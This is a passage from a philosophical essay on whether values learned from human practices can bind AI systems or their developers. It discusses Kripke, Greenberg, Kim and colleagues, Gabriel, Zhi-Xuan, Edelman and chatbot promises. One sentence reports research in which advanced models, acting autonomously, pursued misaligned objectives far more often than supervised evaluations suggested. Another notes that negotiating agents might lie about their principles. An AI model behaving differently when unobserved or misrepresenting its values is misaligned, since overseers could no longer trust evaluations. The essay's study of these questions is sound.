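All four conclusions are descriptions, so Godwin could accept them all and still deny that a promise changes what he ought to do. The same figures could have come from a record of 1,000 challenges to a duel, with 930 accepted and 60 of the 70 refusals condemned as cowardice. The last learner would then conclude that gentlemen must fight.

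### Many rules for one record

A machine can conclude that the group has a rule without yet knowing exactly what the rule is. "People must keep their promises" fits the invented record if the ten uncriticised breaches were oversights. "People must keep their promises unless the other person releases them" fits if those ten promisers had been released. A rule that covers only the promises made before the record ended also fits.

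In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke presents a general form of this difficulty, which he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. In his example, a person has never added numbers as large as 57. All her answers so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 plus 57, she should answer 125 if she has been using addition and 5 if she has been using quaddition.

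Kripke rejects the suggestion that she was adding because she is disposed to answer 125. People are also disposed to make mistakes, he argues, so we can't read the rule off their dispositions unless we already know which answers are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner similarly can't infer people's goals from their behavior without prior information about which actions are mistakes. Kripke adds that her disposition shows only what she *will* answer, not what she *should* answer under the rule.

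Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she meant addition rather than quaddition, a rule that matches addition in every case she has met so far but differs in some others. Many philosophers reject this conclusion. Even if they are right, a finite record always fits more than one rule, so a learner must favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. This often works well for prediction, and quaddition is not a practical worry.

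More records don't resolve every ambiguity, however, including some less far-fetched than quaddition. Suppose all ten uncriticised breaches were secret. The group's rule may allow secret breaches, or it may forbid them and people may criticise only the breaches they hear about. More records of who criticised whom would look the same in both cases. We could ask people whether secret breaches are wrong. But if they say yes and then never object when an old breach comes to light, we have to decide whether their words or their reactions count for more.

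The American legal philosopher Mark Greenberg raises this kind of question about law in "How Facts Make Law" (2004). The words of a statute may suggest one rule, the legislators may have intended another, and the courts may have applied a third. These facts about legal practice yield a definite law only if something settles which of them matter and how much. A further practice, such as judges' habit of following the text, cannot settle this alone, because we would have to ask how that practice counts. Greenberg argues that facts about value must settle it. For example, it may be unfair to punish people under a rule they could not have found in the published text, which is a reason to give weight to the words. He doesn't conclude that all laws are good, since a fair way of reading a statute can still yield a bad one.

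A follower of Hart can answer that the judges' shared practice of identifying law is simply what makes something law, much as being in Milwaukee is a way of being north of Chicago. Greenberg replies that legal practices must make the content of the law intelligible by providing reasons for it. Much of his argument depends on this requirement, and a critic may reject it. But it fits how lawyers argue, since they give reasons for following the text or the legislators' intentions and don't treat the choice as a brute fact.

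The developers of a norm learner face a similar choice about promises broken in secret. They might program it to give more weight to what people say than to what they do. If they do so because it better predicts future criticism, the output still describes the group. They might instead reason that people most need the protection of a promise when they cannot check whether the other person has kept it. The developers would then have a reason to prefer one version of the rule, but one they did not find in the record.

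## Whether values learned from practices are binding

Suppose an AI system that learns norms has studied a town's records and correctly concluded that the town's rules require people to keep their promises. Someone who calls this norm binding could mean that it binds the townspeople, that it requires developers to build systems that follow it, or that it binds the AI system itself. Each claim needs its own support. Developers might have a duty to build a system that keeps its word even if the system, like a lift or a bridge, has no duties.

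If the townspeople have a duty to keep their promises, they had it before anyone trained a machine on their records. The machine's output is evidence of what the town's rules require. Whether the townspeople morally ought to follow those rules depends on something like fair play or consent, which the output does not establish.

A machine can still change what people have reason to do if someone uses it to enforce what it has learned. A predictor that returns only the most likely verdict would classify as wrong even the breaches that nobody in the town criticised. If a bank then refused loans to anyone whose breach was classified as wrong, people would have a new reason to keep promises that their neighbours would have let them break, but this would not give the predictor any authority over them.

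### From a record to a design

Most of the debate is about what developers ought to build. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes "mimetic" machines, which imitate people, from "anchored" machines, which developers tie to intrinsic values such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine might be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in familiar cases, such as when an armed madman asks where your spouse is.

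They argue that relying on imitation alone commits the "naturalistic fallacy". G. E. Moore introduced this term in 1903, and they use it for any attempt to infer an "ought" from an "is". They state the underlying principle as follows, where N*c* means that the conclusion is normative, G*c* that the premises alone ground it, and N*p* that at least one premise is normative:

(N*c* ∧ G*c*) → N*p*

The grounding condition deals with cases like Prior's. "Few people tell the truth" entails "Either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical", but the premise does not support the part about deception. But the condition also makes the principle stronger than anything the logicians proved. If Anscombe is right about her debt to the grocer, and "owes" is a normative word, then ordinary facts can ground a normative one. Kim and colleagues treat the gap as an axiom and do not discuss debts or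 promises, so their argument would not persuade Searle.

But Searle's derivation would not help the developers either. Even if Jones's promise entails that Jones ought to pay Smith, it does not entail that a software company that has only read about the promise ought to do anything. To conclude what it should build, the company needs a premise that connects other people's duties, or their opinions about duties, with its own duties.

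Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also appeals to the distinction between facts and values, but adds, more simply, that people can be mistaken in what they do and believe. This gives developers a reason for caution even if some "ought" does follow from an "is". He also shows that developers still have to make moral choices when they try to avoid them. If a machine learns by imitating a moral expert, someone has to choose the expert. If it learns from everybody, someone has to decide whether to include people who are plainly unethical. Developers who let simulated agents evolve and keep the most moral ones need a way to rank how moral the agents are.

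Giving people what their choices show they want would not solve this. Gabriel points out that people sometimes want things that harm them, want to control other people's private lives, or want others to suffer. He also cites Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had little opportunity or hope may come to accept deprivation. A machine that followed their choices would then give them the least because they had learned to expect so little.

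Spizzirri argues that more data can't settle whether a choice expressed a conviction or a whim, because the ambiguity is between what someone chose and what she ought to have chosen. This confuses two questions. Whether she acted on a whim is a question about her psychology, and we could get evidence by asking her or by seeing whether she chooses the same thing next week. The gap between "is" and "ought" would remain even if we knew everything about her motives.

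His replies to moral realists and constructivists are better. Even if there are objective moral facts and human behaviour partly reflects them, developers would need some way to tell when their data reflected those facts rather than people's biases. Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hold that moral truths result from a rational procedure, so developers might program the procedure instead of its results. But philosophers disagree about the procedure, and records of behaviour cannot show who is right.

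Spizzirri thinks the main danger comes from fixing a system's values in advance, and he wants systems to develop them through continuing interaction with people. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) rejects the idea that machines could learn ethics through simulated evolution, because norms that evolve need not be valid. The same argument applies to Spizzirri's proposal, since norms that develop through interaction need not be valid either. A system that revised its values over years among duellists might become very good at issuing challenges, but to call its revisions improvements, we would need a standard that the interaction does not supply.

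### "Machines ought to have our values"

Developers could make the inference valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker grant this, but in 2018 they called the result "structurally flawed". In 2019 they rejected a similar premise, that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values. Their main objection is that people also behave badly. Research shows that most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from people on Twitter, soon repeated racist and misogynistic remarks.

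The objection about cheating works against a machine that copies behaviour, but "our values" could also mean the standards people use to judge behaviour. Most cheats don't think cheating is right. Kim and colleagues themselves report that people almost never knowingly do what they believe is immoral, and instead describe their actions in ways that excuse them. A developer could therefore say that machines ought to follow the standards people use to criticise one another. Such a machine would not break 7% of its promises just because people do. But the example of slavery still counts against this view, because many slaveholders approved of slavery and criticised people who helped fugitives.

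Kim and colleagues also call the premise self-defeating, arguing that people do not want to have the values they observe in others. This goes too far, since someone can admire a neighbour's honesty and want to be honest too. But people want to have only some of the values they observe, and the premise does not specify which.

Developers can choose whose behavior a machine learns from. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that watched pedestrians and learned from them to keep right. Kim and colleagues suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". Developers can avoid this by choosing polite pedestrians, but then the ethical standard comes from the developers.

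The same problem arises for the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries about whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in an accident. The scenarios did not mention race, so a vehicle based on the responses would not learn to value people differently by race. Kim and colleagues point out that leaving race out was itself an ethical choice. They think the resulting values misrepresent a culture, since they omit its racial prejudice, and are not ethically sound either, since nobody has evaluated its other preferences.

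Another group of researchers combined the responses by a method that Kim and colleagues describe as a Borda count, which gives each option points according to how highly people rank it. To conclude that the winning option is right, we need the premise that whatever gets the most points is the right thing to do. Kim and colleagues challenge this premise by citing Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

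Susan and Michael Anderson were more selective and trained a program on the intuitions of professional ethicists. Their method assumes that ethicists' intuitions usually agree with valid moral principles. Kim and colleagues object that we can't check this without identifying the valid principles some other way, and that ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's. We can check whether a doctor is an expert by seeing whether her patients recover, but there is no similar test for an ethicist.

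### Three principles in place of imitation

Kim and colleagues want to divide the work between ethics and observation. Ethical principles would state conditions that an action has to meet, and data about people would help to show whether it meets them. They apply the principles to "action plans", which combine an act with the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. If C(*a*) stands for agent *a*'s reasons and A(*a*) for the act, the plan is C(*a*) ⇒ₐ A(*a*), and it satisfies their generalization principle if and only if:

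◇ₐ P(∀*x*(C(*x*) ⇒ₓ A(*x*)) ∧ C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while her own reasons still applied and she carried it out. In the paper's example, someone steals a watch from an open display because he would like to have it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for these reasons, shops would lock up their watches and he could not get away with it, so his plan fails the test.

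A similar argument implies that lying promises are wrong. Suppose Jones wants five dollars and can get it from Smith by making a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone did this, Smith would not believe him. Developers could support this prediction by asking lenders how they would respond if such promises became common. The argument depends on these facts about the practice, but the obligation comes from the principle.

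The utilitarian principle requires an agent to choose an act that she can rationally believe will produce at least as much expected utility as any alternative the other principles allow. Local customs affect what this requires. For example, pushing in from a side street may be acceptable where drivers expect it, but a driver should wait for a gap where nobody does.

The remaining principle, respect for autonomy, is that an agent should not adopt a plan she is rationally bound to regard as inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless he gives informed consent. The principle allows her to drag a pedestrian out of the path of a car he has not noticed, because he planned to cross only if no cars were coming.

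Unlike "machines ought to have our values", these principles give developers grounds for rejecting some of what people do. But Kim and colleagues say they are not trying to defend this kind of ethics in detail. They offer a brief argument from the "universality of reason", the idea that reasons which justify an act for one person justify it for anyone they apply to.

That idea is plausible, but it does not obviously lead to the generalization principle. Suppose a woman swims at seven in the morning because the pool is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty pool came at seven, it would be full. Her plan fails the test in the same way as the thief's, but she has done nothing wrong.

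The argument for autonomy has a similar weakness. According to Kim and colleagues, if I interfere with someone's plans for certain reasons, I endorse his interfering with mine for the same reasons, and so I decide not to do what I decide to do. But I can think that someone would be justified in stopping me without deciding to be stopped. Carlsen, for example, can accept that Anand has equally good reasons for trying to win, without himself deciding to lose.

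### Principles in a developer's document

Constitutional AI starts from principles that are already normative. Edelman and colleagues call both it and OpenAI's Model Spec "values-as-text". Publishing such principles shows what a company wants its system to do, but we can still ask why the company ought to build a system that follows them.

Edelman and colleagues mostly worry that such texts give too little guidance. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system told to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the ideas. Consulting the public does not necessarily make the principles clearer, since one such exercise produced the statement "The AI should be fun".

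Gabriel is more concerned with who has the right to choose the principles. People hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so he thinks the task is to find fair principles they can endorse despite disagreeing, not to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. His bridge principle is roughly that developers ought not to impose values on people who reasonably reject them. He supports it by pointing to the diversity of reasonable moral views, but the principle is itself a moral view that some people will reject. A vegetarian who thinks killing animals is terribly wrong may ask why fairness to people who eat meat should limit what a machine does for the animals.

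### Standards agreed for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop the idea of agreement further by proposing negotiated standards for each social role. On their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants. It does not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, and it lets a person's values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others.

They think many developers already train systems this way but misdescribe it. When annotators compare two answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like to receive. Their choices are therefore evidence of how well each answer meets a standard that somebody already chose.

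This also explains why counting preferences can go wrong. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. We may learn from this what would please them, but not whether the model should be allowed to do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, on the ground that mutual respect requires us to take their claims seriously. Similarly, if most annotators do not notice a certain kind of discrimination, it may be better to ask the people who suffer from it.

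A role's standards are not binding just because they belong to the role, since the role of burglar's assistant has standards too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the standards' binding force on "fair and impartial agreement" among suitably placed rational people. Their bridge principle is that developers ought to build systems that meet the standards such people would agree on.

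Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend this principle better than most writers defend theirs. They argue that people will never agree on a single scale for ranking outcomes, but may agree on limited rules for particular systems. Such rules could also benefit self-interested companies and governments. These arguments show why an agreement would be useful, but self-interested parties could make a useful agreement at the expense of people they did not consult. To rule this out, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer the stronger condition that developers be able to justify the standards to everyone affected on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. They leave open exactly what makes an agreement fair.

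Their proposal is weaker when no agreement exists. They suggest that developers could then use the norms people *would* agree on. But the fact that Smith would have lent Jones his car doesn't mean Jones may take it without asking. What people would agree to can be good evidence that a standard is fair, but then developers should adopt the standard because it is fair, and they cannot claim that anyone consented to it.

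### Norms tied to real practices

Edelman and colleagues propose a test for the norms that a system learns. The system has to learn them from "actually normative practices", so that it does not mistake a fashion for a norm. It is not enough that a rule appears in a text or that many people behave in a certain way. They say a norm might differ from other rules because a community accepts it, because it helps people cooperate, or because it came from a legitimate process.

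"Actually normative" can mean two things. It can mean that people use a practice to guide and criticise one another, as Hart described. In this sense, the test excludes fashions but not duelling. It can also mean that a practice deserves to guide people. The test then excludes bad practices, but developers have to know which practices are bad before they can use it. The requirement of a legitimate origin relies on the second meaning, because "legitimate" is an evaluative word.

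Edelman and colleagues also want systems to recognise when one norm or value improves on another from the point of view of the people who hold it. For example, a new value might correct an omission in an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each matters more. In Klingefjord and colleagues' method, participants discuss their values with a language model and then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

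This is close to criticising a practice by its own standards. A critic could tell duellists that if they care whether an accusation is true, they should not settle it by finding out who shoots better. She does not need to persuade them to accept new values. Her bridge principle is that people ought to make their practices fit the standards they already accept.

That premise is modest, but people can become consistent in more than one way. An American slaveholder who professed that all men are created equal could free his slaves or stop professing equality. He couldn't choose between these on the basis of consistency alone. Edelman and colleagues describe the rejection of slavery as progress backed by more general moral principles. That seems right, but then we are using those principles, rather than consistency, to judge which change is the improvement. Similarly, the 89% figure shows that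 people thought a process was fair, but we still need to decide how much weight their approval deserves.

### Alignment to law

Developers could instead build systems that obey the law. An obvious advantage is that the developers are themselves subject to law. Edelman and colleagues also note that law, unlike a list of slogans, comes with precedents, methods of interpretation and obligations attached to roles. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

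The bridge principle is that developers ought to build systems that comply with the law. In a reasonably just democracy, they could defend it by appealing to fairness, coordination or the legitimacy of the legislature. None of these defences covers every law. A machine built to obey the law in the United States in 1850 would have helped return fugitive slaves. Edelman and colleagues also imagine trading bots that follow the letter of financial regulations while violating their spirit. And many moral duties lie outside the law, including most duties to keep small promises to friends. Compliance with the law is therefore more plausible as one requirement among others than as a complete account of what a system should do.

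### Reward as evidence about values

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell claim that evidence about values crosses the gap between "is" and "ought" whenever people learn what they care about. People have beliefs about their own values and revise them, which seems to require evidence. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* repeats the researchers' earlier proposal that our brains treat reward signals as this evidence. It calls values "fictional" in the special sense that we can learn about them only through the reward signals our brains receive, just as we can learn about Harry Potter only through pages or screens.

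This is a plausible account of how someone could discover that she values her friends more than her career. It also allows for mistakes, since evidence can mislead. A man might feel pleasure when he hurts people and still conclude, after reflecting on the rest of his experience, that he does not value cruelty.

The bridge principle is that reward signals are evidence of what a person values. Researchers could support or refute this psychological claim by studying how people learn, but it leads only to conclusions about what someone values. If the man concluded that he *did* value cruelty, he might be right, and developers would still have no reason to build a machine that helped him be cruel. Deriving their duties from his values would require another premise, such as that machines ought to promote whatever people value. The example shows why developers should not accept that premise without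 exceptions.

### The same proposals and a record of duels

The table applies each proposal to the imaginary record from which a norm learner concluded that gentlemen must fight when challenged. It shows whether the proposal would lead developers to build a system that tells gentlemen to fight.

| Premise added to the record | Would the system tell gentlemen to fight? |
|---|---|
| Machines ought to have our values | Yes, if "our" refers to the gentlemen |
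| Machines ought to satisfy the three principles of Kim and colleagues | Probably not, because of the utilitarian principle. The autonomy principle might allow a duel if both men freely consented |
| Machines ought to meet standards that everyone affected could fairly agree on | Probably not, if wives and children have a say |
| Machines ought to follow norms from really normative practices | Yes if acceptance is enough, no if the practice must be legitimate |
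| People ought to live up to their own standards | Not if the gentlemen care most about truth, but perhaps if they care most about showing courage |
| Machines ought to obey the law | No, since killing a man in a duel was murder under English law |
| Machines ought to promote whatever people value | It depends on what the gentlemen value after reflecting on their experience |

Premises that do not depend on gentlemen's approval of duelling exclude it most reliably. The law gives the right answer partly by luck, since English law condemned duels while many lawmakers admired them, and another country's law might have endorsed duelling.

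### Whether the system itself is bound

None of these premises yet establishes that the machine has a duty. Kim and colleagues want machines to simulate moral reasoning, but the agent in their formulas is a person. In the case of a self-driving ambulance, they apply the generalization principle to whoever designed its software. If the ambulance uses its siren on non-emergency trips, the designer has acted wrongly.

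People say that machines ought to do things. A lift ought to stop level with the floor, and an engineer can criticise it if it does not. The criticism means only that the lift falls short of a standard we use for lifts, not that it has wronged the passengers. An AI system can plainly be subject to oughts of this kind. It is harder to say whether it could have a duty and deserve blame for breaking it.

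Spizzirri approaches this through "guidance control", a concept from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Someone has guidance control when she acts through mechanisms that are her own and respond to reasons. On Spizzirri's account, a system with it would recognise morally relevant features of a situation, react suitably to them, act differently if the reasons were different, and keep coherent values across contexts. He thinks we can ask whether a system has these abilities without first settling whether it is conscious.

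Spizzirri doubts that training a system to score well is enough. A table that lists "2" as the answer to "1 + 1" gives the same output as a calculator, but only the calculator computes the sum. A system trained on human feedback may likewise give ethical answers because they earn high scores rather than because it responds to moral reasons. He cites 2025 research in which advanced models, when they could act on their own, pursued misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations had suggested.

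That research is a reason not to rely on good behaviour during training, but it does not settle whether a system can have duties, since people who break their promises have duties too. Training with rewards does not settle it either, because a child who first tells the truth for praise can later understand why lying is wrong. The answer depends on how the system now responds to reasons, and Spizzirri admits that nobody yet knows how to test this reliably.

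He also thinks genuine moral capacity needs a "live connection" to the moral domain, which a system with fixed values lacks. This condition seems too strict. A man who promises to look after a friend's money and is then stranded alone on an island still has that obligation, even if his values never change again.

A system might nevertheless seem to accept a rule in Hart's sense if it uses the rule to criticise conduct. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers by comparing them with written principles and then revises them. Spizzirri replies that the model learns which revisions count as compliant, not what the principles mean. One way to test this would be with new cases in which following a principle's wording defeats its purpose. If the model recognised and explained the problem, that would be some evidence that it understands the principle. But Hart's participants also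 regard the rule as a standard for themselves, and a model could write excellent criticism without doing so.

### A promise from a chatbot

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells Smith, "I promise you will have your refund by Friday." The shop probably owes Smith the refund, as it would if a clerk had said this. Whether the chatbot owes him anything depends on what a promise is.

On Searle's original account, a promiser has to be conscious and know what he is doing. His later theory gives collective acceptance a larger role, and a group could accept a rule that certain systems make promises in their own name. People already treat companies as making promises, although a company has no mind apart from the people in it. But a company has money that Smith can claim. If a chatbot owned nothing and nobody had to act on its behalf, Smith would gain very little from the rule.

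Under theories that do not rely on such a rule, a promiser must meet more conditions. Hume's promiser risks never being trusted again, which matters only to someone who needs trust. Scanlon's promiser deliberately gives an assurance, knowing that the other person wants it. A system that produced the right words without that knowledge or intention would not meet Scanlon's conditions, though it could still mislead Smith, and the shop that put it there might be to blame. For Gilbert, the system would have to be ready to commit itself jointly with Smith, and it is unclear what would count as readiness in a chatbot.

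Raz's theory might seem more favourable, since it could be desirable for AI systems to be able to bind themselves. Edelman and colleagues expect AI agents to negotiate contracts and even engage in diplomacy, and suggest that such agents could make commitments based on their values. Each agent would then learn what outcomes the other cares about and which norms it will follow. Edelman and colleagues call for ways to check an agent's integrity, since it might lie about its principles.

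These agents would mainly gain the ability to predict one another. That is valuable, but being predictable is not the same as making a promise. A traveller can rely on a punctual train without the train owing her anything. Murphy's objection to Raz also applies to machines, since it might be useful for them to have the power to bind themselves even if they don't have it.

It is also difficult to hold a system to account if it changes after making a promise. Jones is the same person on Friday as when he made his promise on Monday, so Smith knows whom to blame. But a developer might retrain the chatbot on Wednesday, or replace it with a different model under the same name. If Smith complained to the new model, it might apologise, but it is doubtful that it would be apologising for anything it had done. Smith could still complain to the shop, which would be there on Friday and able to pay him.
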